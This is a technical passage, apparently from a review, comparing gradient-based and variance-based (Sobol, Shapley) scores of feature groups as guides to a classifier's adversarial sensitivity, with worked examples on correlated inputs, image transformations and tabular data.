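6. Estimate the closed index as S_G ≈ 1 − Σ [f(Qⱼ) − f(Rⱼ)]² / 2NV.

Step 5 works because Pⱼ and Rⱼ differ only in G, and half the average squared difference between two independent draws equals their variance. In step 6, Qⱼ and Rⱼ share only G's values, so their differences measure the variance that knowing G leaves unexplained.

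For g groups, the whole procedure takes N(g + 2) forward passes and no gradients. With eight groups and N = 1,000, that is 10,000 passes. The number of features doesn't affect this count, so grouping features reduces the computation.

How large N must be depends on the index. In a linear model with normal inputs, the standard error of a total index is about √(2/N) times the index, or 4.5% of it at N = 1,000. Small total indices are therefore no harder to estimate, relative to their size, than large ones. Small closed indices are harder because step 6 subtracts a noisy number close to 1 from 1, so an index of 0.01 can easily come out negative. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) describes an alternative that averages f(Qⱼ)·[f(Rⱼ) − f(Pⱼ)] and is accurate for small indices. It uses the same model runs, and if the group has no effect, every term is exactly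 zero. According to the same paper, common estimators can give a closed index larger than the total index, which is impossible for the true values.

*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) compared estimators of the total index while randomly varying the test function, the input distribution and the number of model runs. Jansen's estimator was among the most accurate, both for ranking inputs and for recovering the true values. For closed indices, *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) found that the standard "pick-freeze" estimator, which holds one group of inputs fixed and redraws the rest, did best when the index was large and poorly when it was small.

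In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) computed the indices for a small network that predicts diabetes from eight clinical features. Using samples of up to 65,536 points, they found that glucose, body mass index and age mattered most. A network retrained on those three features and insulin was about 80% accurate, compared with 82.5% for the original and 69% for one trained on the other four features. This supports the ranking, although a retrained network's accuracy reflects the information the features contain, which the original network may use differently.

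Researchers have applied variance-based attribution to larger convolutional networks by scoring regions or transformations of the image. Miao and Matveev call the method practically impossible to apply to such networks, which is reasonable if every pixel is a separate input.

### Choosing what varies and which output to decompose

A Sobol index depends on the distribution of the inputs. It measures the model's dependence on a group if the inputs vary across the range found in the data, and local sensitivity if they vary only within a small ball around one input. For small independent noise with standard deviation σ in every feature, the margin is almost linear and its variance is about σ²(g₁² + … + g_d²), where gᵢ is the margin's slope with respect to feature i. A group's index is then its share of the squared slopes, which is its ℓ2 gradient share. The two methods therefore differ only when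 the inputs vary enough for the slopes to change.

This agreement holds only for the ℓ2 share, even if the noise is drawn from the whole ℓ∞ budget. In the ten-feature example, suppose each feature moves independently and uniformly between −ε and ε. The resulting change in margin has a standard deviation of about 1.7ε for each group, so both have an index of one half. But an attacker can lower the margin by 3ε through A and by 9ε through B, because the attacker can move all nine of B's features in the directions that lower the margin, while random changes to them mostly cancel.

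Changing a feature's units, for example by replacing x₁ with z = 3x₁, changes its slope but not its Sobol index over the data, because the patients and the model's outputs stay the same. Any other one-to-one re-expression, such as taking logarithms, has the same effect. This makes the index convenient for comparing features in different units, such as sodium level and heart rate, but it doesn't reflect how far an attacker may move either one.

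The attribution also depends on which output is decomposed. Probabilities saturate, so with two classes, lowering the margin from 12 to 8 changes the predicted probability by only 0.0003. The logit of the probability, log(p/(1 − p)), doesn't saturate. With two classes it equals the margin, and with more it is a smooth version of the margin that takes every rival class into account. Decomposing the loss gives more weight to inputs that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong. It can also create interactions between groups that don't interact in the margin, because the loss is a nonlinear function of the margin.

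If we attack every input first and then decompose the variance of the resulting loss or fall in margin, the indices identify the groups whose values make an input easy to attack. This could help a hospital decide which records to check, but these groups can differ from the ones the attacker changes. Suppose the margin is 3 + ab and the attacker may change only b, by at most ε. The fall is ε|a|, so it varies between inputs only because a varies. Feature a then gets an index of 1 and b gets 0, even though the attacker changes only b. In the ten-feature example, the best ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by 12ε at every input. The fall has no variance to divide, so the indices are undefined even though the model is vulnerable.

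### Image regions and image transformations

In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) applied Sobol indices to regions of a single image. They laid an 11×11 grid over the image and gave each cell a random value between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the cell unchanged, 0 replaces it with a fixed baseline such as black, and values in between mix the two. They took these values from a sequence that covers the possible combinations more evenly than independent draws would. Each cell's score is its total Sobol index for the network's target-class output. With N = 32, the method needs 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 forward passes per image.

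The scores were tested by deletion, which replaces pixels with grey in order of importance and records how quickly the class score falls. The table shows the results for 2,000 ImageNet images, where lower values are better. Integrated Gradients accumulates gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual one, and RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the class score it produces.

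| Method | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total Sobol index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Plain gradient | 0.174 | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

The Sobol method beat RISE on all four networks with about half as many forward passes. It matched Integrated Gradients only on the first network and was slightly worse on the other three, although Fel and colleagues say that it matches Integrated Gradients. It also beat the plain gradient on all four, but only narrowly on EfficientNet. These results don't show that the method would identify the regions an attacker could exploit, because deletion replaces whole regions with grey, which is a much larger change than most attacks allow, and Fel and colleagues didn't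 test any attacks. Hsieh and colleagues did use attacks, and the plain gradient was one of the best rankings in their experiments.

Masking makes the Sobol score closer to a contribution score than to a measure of sensitivity. In the ten-feature example, multiplying each feature by an independent random value between 0 and 1 gives feature i a variance of gᵢ²xᵢ²/12. A feature with a value of zero therefore gets no variance, although an attacker can exploit it as easily as at any other value. With a black baseline, the Sobol score has the same bias against dark image regions that Hsieh and colleagues criticized in contribution scores.

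Fel and colleagues' text experiments show how much the distribution of masks matters. For a BERT model that classifies film reviews, they ranked the words in a review and then deleted up to 20 of them in that order. Ranking by total Sobol indices scored 0.662, while ranking by the effect of removing each word on its own scored 0.531 (lower is again better). They explain that their masks removed half of the words on average, often including the ones that decided the prediction. With masks that removed far fewer words, the Sobol score improved to 0.527.

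In *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025) studied transformations of the whole image. They randomly varied the brightness (by a factor of 0 to 2), rotation (up to 30° either way) and tilt (up to 20° either way) of one weld photograph, and decomposed the variance of a defect classifier's logit. They fitted a polynomial to 1,000 model runs and computed the sensitivity indices from its coefficients, without running the network again.

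Tilt alone explained 37% of the variance, brightness 17% and rotation 11%. The interaction between brightness and tilt explained 16%, that between rotation and tilt 10%, that between brightness and rotation 3%, and the three-way interaction 6%. The paper's text gives 3% as the separate influence of brightness and of rotation, but its table shows that this is their interaction. Adding up the terms that involve each factor gives total indices of 69% for tilt, 42% for brightness and 30% for rotation. If rotation and tilt form one geometric group, its closed index is 58%, which includes the interaction between them.

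Bahr and colleagues also photographed a BMW emblem 100 times, varying its lighting and rotation. Rotation explained 37% of the variance, brightness 23% and their interaction 40%. A large interaction is plausible, since the brightness range began at zero lux and rotating an emblem can't matter much in the dark. The percentages are rough, though, because the polynomial's relative error was 0.23, compared with 0.057 for the weld. Both sets of results depend on the chosen ranges and on a single image or emblem. Starting the brightness range at a normal indoor level would probably have lowered the index for brightness without any change to the network.

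*Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025) decomposed the activations of units inside AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. The study used 12 transformations in two sets and grouped the parameters of each transformation, such as the size and position of an erased rectangle. It also varied the order of the transformations. Order had low closed indices but high total indices, so it affected the activations mainly by changing the effects of other variables.

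Their results also show that the choice of output matters, because a transformation can explain a noticeable part of the variance in hidden units while barely reducing accuracy. Flipping images horizontally produced clear patterns of sensitivity inside the networks, but AlexNet's accuracy fell only from 56.3% to 56.2%. A shift in hue reduced it to 33.9%.

All three studies measure an average response to random changes, and none searched for the mask, tilt or colour shift that would do the most damage. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) notes that Sobol indices describe fluctuation around the mean and become less appropriate when the interest lies in the tails of the output, and an attacker is interested in one of those tails. Suppose a margin equals 3 + *b*, but drops by 10 when feature *a* falls in a narrow interval containing one in 1,000 of its values. If *b* is standard normal, the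 index of *a* is only about 9%. Yet an attacker who can move *a* into the interval lowers the margin by 10, which would take a change of 10 standard deviations in *b*. If the interval contains one value in a million, the index of *a* is 0.01%, and a sample of 1,000 inputs would almost certainly miss the interval. The gradient would miss it too, because the slope in *a* is zero on both sides of each edge, so finding the interval would require a search over the values of *a*.

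### The Poincaré inequality

Sobol indices and gradients are connected by a theorem. A function that varies a lot must have steep slopes somewhere, and a Poincaré inequality makes this exact:

Var(h) ≤ C · E[h′(x)²].

The constant C depends only on the distribution of x. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (Roustant, Barthe and Iooss, 2018) gives methods for computing C for many distributions. C is σ² for a normal variable with standard deviation σ, and 1/π² for a uniform variable between 0 and 1.

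To apply the inequality to a group, hold every feature outside G fixed, so that f becomes a function of G's values alone. The inequality bounds its variance by C times its mean squared gradient. Averaging both sides over the features outside G gives

T_G ≤ C_G · E[‖∇_G f‖²] / Var(f),

where ∇_G f contains only the group's slopes. A group with several features needs a version of the inequality for several dimensions. A standard bound that Heredia (2026), in *On Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Multivariate Liouville Distributions*, sets out gives C_G = 1 for any number of independent standard normal features. Features within a group may also depend on one another, as long as the groups are independent, though finding the constant is then harder.

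In the ten-feature example with independent normal inputs, each group has a mean squared gradient of 9, and the output variance is 18. The bound on each group's total index is therefore 9/18, or one half, which is also the index's exact value. For normal inputs, the bound is exact whenever the model is linear in the group's features.

The mean squared gradient is usually quicker to estimate than the index. In *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, Kucherenko and Song (2016) note that computing every derivative by backpropagation takes at most about six times as long as one evaluation of the model, however many inputs it has. Averages of derivatives also generally need fewer samples. It therefore makes sense to compute the bound first and discard groups for which it is below, say, 5%. The discarded groups are sure to have small indices,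 but some of the remaining groups may too, because a large bound doesn't imply a large index. In *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) warn that the gradient and index rankings are similar only for linear and nearly linear models and can be very different for highly nonlinear ones.

A lower bound helps to show when this might happen. For a standard normal feature, Kucherenko and Song prove that the square of the average slope is at most the variance that the total index measures. Combining the two bounds gives

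(E[∂f/∂xᵢ])² ≤ Tᵢ · Var(f) ≤ E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²].

The two bounds differ by the variance of the slope. If a feature's slope hardly changes across the data, the bounds are close together, so its gradient score and Sobol index must agree. If the slope keeps changing sign, the lower bound may be near zero while the upper bound is very large. Both bounds are computed from the same gradients, so this check requires no extra model runs.

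The upper bound has other limits:

- It depends on how a feature is expressed. Roustant and colleagues consider f = x₁ + x₂ with standard normal inputs, where the bound is exact. If percentiles replace the raw values, the Sobol indices stay the same but the mean squared gradient becomes infinite, because a tiny change in percentile is a large change in value at the extremes.
- It can be too large even for simple models. With uniform inputs, the bound for a linear model is 22% too high. Giving less weight to slopes near the ends of the range makes it exact. Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, found that such weights greatly improved the bounds for a flood model.
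- Heavy-tailed distributions have no finite constant, so the unweighted bound doesn't exist for them. This could affect laboratory values with very long tails.
- The output must not jump. A network of ReLU units satisfies this condition, but one that first rounds its inputs does not, so it can have a mean squared gradient of zero and a large Sobol index.

### A margin on which the two methods disagree

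Consider a margin with a steady trend in one feature and a small, rapid ripple in another:

f = x_A + 0.1 sin(100 x_B),

where x_A and x_B are independent standard normal features and each forms its own group. (Adding a constant to the margin would change none of the scores.)

The slope in x_A is always 1. The slope in x_B is 10 cos(100 x_B), whose square averages 50, so group B has 50/51, or 98%, of the mean squared gradient. But the x_B term shifts the output by at most 0.1 in either direction. Its variance is only 0.005, compared with 1 for x_A, so group B has about 0.5% of the output variance.

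The Poincaré inequality still holds. Its bound for A is 0.995, which is exact, but its bound for B is about 50, which is useless because no index can exceed 1. Comparing the average slope in x_B, which is practically zero, with the mean squared slope of 50 would reveal the problem.

Suppose an attacker starts from x_A = x_B = 0 and can change one feature by up to a budget ε. Lowering x_A by ε lowers the margin by ε. Lowering x_B by ε lowers the margin by 0.1 sin(100ε) until x_B reaches the bottom of the ripple, about 0.016 away, and a larger budget lowers it no further. The table compares these drops in the margin with the first-order estimate for B, which is 10ε, and with B's Sobol index when both features are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation ε.

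| Budget | Fall through A | Fall through B | First-order estimate for B | B's share of local variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.084 | 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5% |

At a budget of 0.01, B is more than eight times as exploitable as A, which matches the gradient ranking. The ranking reverses at a budget of 0.1, and at a budget of 1, A is ten times as exploitable as B, which matches the ranking by the Sobol index over the data. The starting point doesn't explain the reversal, because the fall through B at a budget of 0.1 is also almost exactly 0.1 when averaged over all starting points.

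Whether the attacker can flip the prediction depends on the margin at the starting point. If the margin is 0.05, a change of just over 0.005 to B is enough, while A requires a change of more than 0.05. If the margin is 0.2, no change to B can flip the prediction. A group like B is therefore dangerous mainly for inputs close to the decision boundary.

### Which method suits which budget?

For budgets small enough that the slopes hardly change, the gradient score is the better choice. It takes less computation, and its norm can be chosen to match the threat model, which isn't possible with a Sobol index. In the sine example, this range extends to a budget of roughly 0.01, at which the first-order estimate for B is about 19% too high. For a real network, the limit has to be found by testing, for example by comparing the predicted fall with the fall an attack causes at a few budgets.

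A Sobol index over the data suits changes as large as the normal variation between records, such as those that occur when a sensor fails, a hospital switches laboratories, or someone substitutes one patient's results for another's. The index describes the typical effect of such a change. An attacker who can choose among the substitutes will do more damage, and the index doesn't measure how much more.

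For budgets in between, one could compute Sobol indices with noise matched to the budget, as in the last column of the table. This captures the reversal in the sine example, which has only two features, but it works less well with many. In a hospital record with 912 entries, random noise with a total ℓ2 size of ε typically moves the input only about ε/30 along the direction an attacker would choose. The noise stays much closer to the original input along that direction than the attacker would, so it may miss a region where one group's effect levels off. Making the noise 30 times larger would correct this distance but take the input far outside the budget. A group-restricted attack at the actual budget avoids this problem, so it is the better method here, although it needs more computation.

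No published study appears to have directly compared gradient scores and Sobol indices as predictors of what an attacker can do through each group. The theory shows that the two can disagree by any amount, but not how often they do in trained networks. Checks that use only natural variation would tend to miss a group with a large gradient share and a small total index, like B in the sine example, even though it may be the easiest group to exploit with a small perturbation.

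## What happens when the inputs are correlated?

Correlation among the inputs changes variance-based scores even when the model and the attacker stay the same, but it does not affect gradient scores. The inputs in the ten-feature example have been independent so far, but real inputs seldom are. In a hospital record, several laboratory values rise together when a patient's kidneys fail, and each hour's heart rate is close to the previous hour's.

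Suppose first that B's nine features correlate at 0.5 with one another and not at all with x₁. Their sum had a variance of 9 when they were independent. Each of the 36 pairs now adds 1, bringing the variance to 45, while A's variance stays at 9. B's Sobol index, its share of the output variance, therefore rises from 1/2 to 45/54, or 5/6. The higher index correctly describes the data, because B's features now tend to move together and cancel less often. But the correlation makes no difference to an attacker, who could always move all nine in the same direction.

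In this case the two groups are still independent of each other, so each has a well-defined share. Correlation between groups causes a more serious problem.

### Why the variance no longer divides

A variance decomposition works because its terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, use a linear model to explain what goes wrong when inputs are correlated. The model's variance then contains a covariance term for every pair of correlated inputs, and each of these terms belongs to both inputs. If all ten features in the example correlate at 0.5, the variance of the margin is 9 + 45 + 27 = 81, where 9 comes from A, 45 from B, and 27 from the covariance between them.

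The usual formulas give strange results when the inputs are correlated. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, apply them to a linear function of two correlated normal inputs. For f = x₁ + x₂ with unit variances and a correlation of 0.5, the separate effects are 1.5x₁ and 1.5x₂, and the interaction is −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The function has no interaction, but the formula produces one because the separate effects count the shared part twice. The variances of the three terms add up to 5.25, while the variance of f is 3.

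The closed and total indices are still defined, but a group's closed index can now exceed its total index, which is impossible when the groups are independent. With all ten features correlated, x₁ also helps predict B, because given x₁, each of B's features has an expected value of 0.5x₁. The expected margin is then 7.5x₁, which has a variance of 56.25, so A's closed index is 56.25/81 = 0.694. For A's total index, we condition on B's nine features instead. This leaves x₁ with 55% of its variance and the margin with a variance of 4.95, so the total index is 4.95/81 = 0.061, about an eleventh of the closed index.

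The shared variance explains the gap. Of the 81 units, only A can explain 4.95, only B can explain 24.75, and either group can explain the remaining 51.3. Both closed indices include all of the shared part and neither total index includes any of it, so the closed indices of A and B add up to 1.63 and their total indices to 0.37.

Il Idrissi and colleagues draw the shared part as the overlap of two circles, but the shared part can be negative, which an area can't show. If x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of −0.9 and the output is their sum, each has a closed index of 0.05 and a total index of 0.95. One feature alone is a poor predictor of the sum because the other usually cancels it, but both together determine the sum exactly.

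Statisticians have extended the decomposition to dependent inputs, but Owen and Prieur point out two faults in the main extension. It requires every combination of individually possible values to have at least a fixed fraction of the probability it would have if the inputs were independent, and even two correlated normal variables fail this condition. It can also give negative importances, so a feature that the model uses may rank below an unused one, which has an importance of zero.

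### Shapley effects

Art Owen proposed in 2014 to divide the explained variance by Shapley's rule, using the closed Sobol index of a set of groups as its value. With two groups, a group's Shapley effect is the average of its closed and total indices:

φ_A = ½ (S_A + T_A).

In the fully correlated example, the Shapley effects are 0.378 for A and 0.622 for B. Each group gets the variance that only it can explain, plus half of the shared part. Shapley effects always add up to 1, and they are never negative because learning more features can't reduce the variance explained.

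| Score of group A | All features independent | B's features correlated with each other | All ten features correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient share, ℓ∞ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient share, ℓ2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Closed Sobol index | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Shapley effect | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The three columns differ only in their data. The model is the same in each, and so is the largest fall in margin that an attacker can cause through either group under an ordinary norm.

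When inputs are correlated, Shapley effects can be badly wrong about adversarial sensitivity. In *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, Iooss and Prieur (2017) consider a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, where the two inputs have correlation ρ. The ignored input gets a Shapley effect of ρ²/2. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about 40% of the variance, even though an attacker can't affect the output by changing x₂. The total index of x₂ is correctly zero, but a total index of zero doesn't prove that a model ignores an input. If x₂ were an exact copy of x₁, both would have a total index of zero, even though the model uses x₁.

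Owen and Prieur give an even more extreme example. In f = 10⁶x₁ + x₂, where x₁ always equals 10⁶x₂, changing x₁ by one standard deviation has a trillion times the effect of changing x₂ by one of its own, yet each input gets a Shapley effect of one half. They consider this reasonable because f is a function of either input alone on such data. But an attacker who can change only one input would much prefer x₁.

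With more than two groups, the closed and total indices don't always bound the Shapley effect, so computing them can't replace computing the effect itself. Iooss and Prieur found that the effect lies between the two indices in several linear models with normal inputs, but not in Y = X₁ + X₂X₃ when X₁ and X₃ are correlated. With unit variances and a correlation of 0.7, X₃ has a closed index of 0.245, a total index of 0.255 and a Shapley effect of 0.291.

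Knowing what causes the correlation can determine how to divide the shared part. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) describes each input as the result of its causes plus an independent noise term, then attributes the network's output variance to the noise terms. Each input is therefore credited only with the variation it adds, not with what it inherits from its causes. In the ten-feature example, if A causes B, A's contribution is its closed index, 0.694. If B causes A, it is A's total index, 0.061. The Shapley effect averages the two, which makes sense when the direction is unknown. However, the method assumes a known causal graph with no hidden common causes, and in a hospital record, two measurements most likely move together because of an illness that isn't recorded, which would violate that assumption.

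### Drawing the borders where correlation is weak

The difficulties with variance shares come from correlation between groups, so choosing different groups can remove them. Broto, Bachoc and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Sensitivity indices for independent groups of variables* for models that add together one function per group, where the groups are independent of each other. In these models, a feature's Shapley effect is its group's Sobol index multiplied by the feature's share within the group. The effects of a group's members add up to exactly the group's index, however many members the other groups have.

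In the second column of the table, A's score is therefore 1/6 whether B counts as one player or nine. But in the third column, A's Shapley effect falls from 0.378 when B is one player to 0.179 when B's nine features are separate players. Each of these features can partly substitute for x₁, so by the time x₁ joins, some of them have usually explained most of the shared variance.

Independent groups also reduce the computation. For a linear model with normal inputs, Broto and colleagues could compute exact Shapley effects almost instantly for up to 15 features, but their method became impractical at about 30 because it stores a number for every subset of features. In a nuclear-safety study with 12 inputs in two independent groups of six, they needed 128 conditional variances instead of 4,096.

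Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, build such groups automatically by repeatedly merging the most dependent features. They measure dependence with the maximal information coefficient, which also detects nonlinear relations that ordinary correlation can miss. For example, a feature with values symmetric around zero has no correlation with its square, although it determines the square. They also explain that, without grouping, when many features carry the same information, each gets so little credit that they all rank at the bottom, below independent features that matter less.

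However, merging correlated inputs into one group may not suit the defender. If two suppliers each report a measure of kidney function, a defender who has to decide which supplier to secure can't do so once their data are merged. A better approach is to keep the groups separate and report the closed and total indices together. The difference between the indices shows how much of the variance either supplier's data could explain.

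### Conditional or independent sampling

Two ways to fill in absent groups with values from the data are conditional sampling, which fits the values to the known groups, and independent sampling, which ignores the known groups. The two methods agree when the groups are independent, as Miroshnikov and colleagues prove for Shapley scores over groups. When the groups are dependent, the methods differ even in simple cases.

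In the fully correlated example, the expression 3x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ equals 3 when x₁ = 1 and the other features are zero. At this input, independent sampling attributes 3 to A and nothing to B, because B's features are at their averages. Conditional sampling attributes 5.25 to A and −2.25 to B, because B's features are each below the value of about 0.5 expected when x₁ = 1.

Researchers disagree about whether to use conditional or independent sampling, and Sarpong and Commey summarize both positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that conditional sampling confuses association with causation, and recommended independent sampling for almost every use. Aas, Jullum and Løland favored conditional sampling for risk management, because independent sampling evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur and can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. One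 compromise is to sample independently but keep only realistic combinations.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the answer depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health-survey data on 25,535 people. Conditional sampling credited body mass index, which the model didn't use, because it correlates with features the model did use. This is a mistake if the aim is to explain the model, but it can be useful for an auditor who suspects that a model uses permitted features as a proxy for a forbidden one.

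Chen and colleagues then ran one test for each purpose. In the first, a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers would default, and each applicant could set up to ten features to their average values, starting with the top-ranked one. Rankings from independent sampling reduced the predicted risk far more than rankings from conditional sampling. This result was almost certain in advance, because for a linear model the independent score of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the change the test measures. In the second test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and they looked for those genes with Lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one feature from a correlated set and drop the rest. Conditional sampling recovered more of the 40 genes than independent sampling, because it gave credit to genes that Lasso had dropped.

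An attacker, like the loan applicant, can change the output only by changing inputs the model uses, so independent sampling is the better choice for questions about exploitation. The main objection to independent sampling, that it produces unrealistic inputs, is also much weaker here, because attackers can use such inputs too unless the system rejects them.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a related stability result for conditional Shapley scores, which are nearly the same for models that nearly agree on the data. Independent sampling doesn't guarantee this. Their simplest example is a model that outputs 1 inside a rectangle of input values that never occur in the data and 0 everywhere else. On real data it behaves exactly like a model that always outputs 0, yet independent sampling gives its features nonzero scores. They consider this a weakness because retraining a model could change its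 explanation without changing its predictions. For adversarial sensitivity, however, the nonzero scores are useful because an attacker might be able to supply inputs inside the rectangle.

### Sensitivity in directions the data never show

Gradients have the opposite problem to Shapley effects, because they do not reflect how the data are distributed. Suppose x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, and compare the linear models 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂. Both return x₁ on every record, so no test on real data can distinguish them. But the ℓ2 norm of the gradient is 0.71 for the first model and 6.40 for the second.

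The two models respond differently only when the copies move apart, in which case the first doesn't respond and the second has a slope of 6.36 per unit of ℓ2 distance. Both have a slope of 0.71 when the copies move together. The copies are identical in every record, so training on such data gives no reason to prefer one model to the other.

An attacker who can change the copies separately can exploit the extra sensitivity. When both copies are 1 and the decision boundary is at zero, flipping the first model's decision takes an ℓ2 change of at least 1.41. Flipping the second model's decision takes 0.16, by lowering x₁ by 0.12 and raising x₂ by 0.10. A system that checked whether the copies agree would stop this attack, and the second model's decision would then be as hard to flip as the first's.

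Conditional sampling can't detect the difference between the models, because it only evaluates them on inputs where they agree. Independent sampling detects it if the copies are in different groups. If they are in the same group, drawing the whole group at once keeps them equal and hides the difference again. Grouping correlated features therefore makes the variance shares meaningful but hides any sensitivity to disagreement within a group. A gradient score or a group-restricted attack still reveals this sensitivity.

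How often training produces models like the second one depends on the initial weights. When x₁ and x₂ are identical, each step of gradient descent changes both weights of a linear model by the same amount. The difference between the weights therefore keeps its random initial value unless something such as weight decay shrinks it. A difference of 9, as in 5x₁ − 4x₂, would be unusual for a single pair, but a network with many redundant inputs has many such pairs.

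*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. If the training data lie entirely in a linear subspace, the trained network keeps a large gradient at right angles to it. The lower bound on this gradient grows with the fraction of directions in which the data never vary and with the fraction of hidden units that are active. A large gradient doesn't by itself guarantee that a small adversarial perturbation exists, but it may be enough if the network is smooth. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) concludes from this analysis that training barely changes the gradients in these directions.

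Part of a group's gradient score may therefore be left over from the random starting weights. This probably matters most for highly redundant groups, such as 48 hourly readings of a measurement that changes slowly. To estimate how much is left over, one can use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the data vary most, then compute the gradient's size along those directions and at right angles to them. The split is only approximate on real data, because one must decide how little variation to count as none. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* warns that simple methods can mistake directions outside the data for directions within it, especially when the data lie on a curved surface.

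The budget can also account for correlation if changes are measured by Mahalanobis distance, which is relative to the covariance of the data. Moving two correlated features apart then uses more of the budget than moving them together. With a Mahalanobis budget of ε, a linear margin can fall by at most ε times its standard deviation, which is 9ε in the fully correlated example. An attacker who can change only A can lower the margin by 2.2ε, or 25% of that maximum, and the square of 25% is A's total Sobol index. If the attacker instead tampers with A at its source, so that B's features follow as they usually do, the margin falls by 7.5ε, or 83% of the maximum, and the square of 83% is A's closed index. For linear models with normal inputs, the two indices therefore describe two different attackers, though implausible changes use more of the budget for both. Attacks on tabular data can instead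 impose relations between columns as strict rules.

### Rankings that change with the training seed

If several models fit correlated data equally well, the importance ranking may depend on which one training happens to produce. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have all three of these properties when features are collinear:

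- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: it decides the order of every pair.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some trained model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models.

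Stated this way, the theorem nearly restates its assumption, so the main question is when that assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it must hold if the two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure is random and treats them alike, since each order then occurs half the time. They list three ways to avoid this result: no correlation, a procedure that always produces the same model, and a procedure with a built-in preference for some features. The first is doubtful, because two independent features with equal effects would also differ only by chance in any trained model. Correlation makes the disagreement larger. A boosted-tree model, which adds small decision trees one after another, tends to take most of the shared signal from whichever feature it picks first.

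They tested this on synthetic data with 20 features in four groups of five. They trained boosted trees with 50 random seeds and scored the features with SHAP. At a correlation of 0.9 within groups, models trained with different seeds ranked two features from the same group in opposite orders 48% of the time, compared with less than 2% for features from different groups. Each seed also used a different split into training and test data, which inflates such figures. In a separate experiment on breast-cancer data, keeping the split fixed reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%. These models were trees, so the percentages may not carry over to neural networks.

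High correlation alone didn't make the order of a pair unstable. In the breast-cancer data, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed order in 48% of comparisons. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order changed in only 2%.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting a tie when the difference between two features' scores is small compared with its standard error. In the synthetic data, averaging 25 models reduced disagreements within groups to below 1%. But the order of the most unstable pair of features in the breast-cancer data still changed 30% of the time with 25 models. The rate fell to zero with 50, but probably only because the study trained 50 models in total, so there was only one average and nothing to compare it with.

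A ranking of adversarial sensitivity can change when the model is retrained and still be correct, because an attacker faces one deployed model and the ranking has to be faithful to that model. Averaging over seeds would describe a typical model and could hide a weakness specific to the one in use. Stability matters for longer-term decisions, such as which supplier's data to secure, because the hospital will probably retrain the model many times.

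The stable ranking between groups in this experiment is encouraging for such decisions, but SHAP measures contribution rather than sensitivity. In the duplicated-feature example, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 5x₁ − 4x₂ give the pair the same total contribution on every record, but its ℓ∞ sensitivity is 1 in the first model and 9 in the second. A group's contribution can therefore stay the same across seeds while its sensitivity varies widely. Anyone who wants a sensitivity ranking that holds after retraining should repeat the gradient scores or attacks on several trained models.

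## What do the constraints of tabular data change?

Correlation makes some combinations of values in a table unlikely, and the table's rules make others impossible. For example, a patient can't have two blood types, and a total has to equal the sum of its parts. These rules limit how an attacker can alter the inputs, so they can change a feature group's score even when the model stays the same.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and describes three types of rule. Mutability rules list the columns an attacker can't change, such as date of birth. Structural rules set each column's type and range, for example by requiring an age to be a whole number from 0 to 120. The third type covers dependencies between columns, for example by capping a loan at a certain percentage of income. An attack that breaks any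 of these rules produces a row that an automated check or an expert can easily reject.

### Columns that can't move freely

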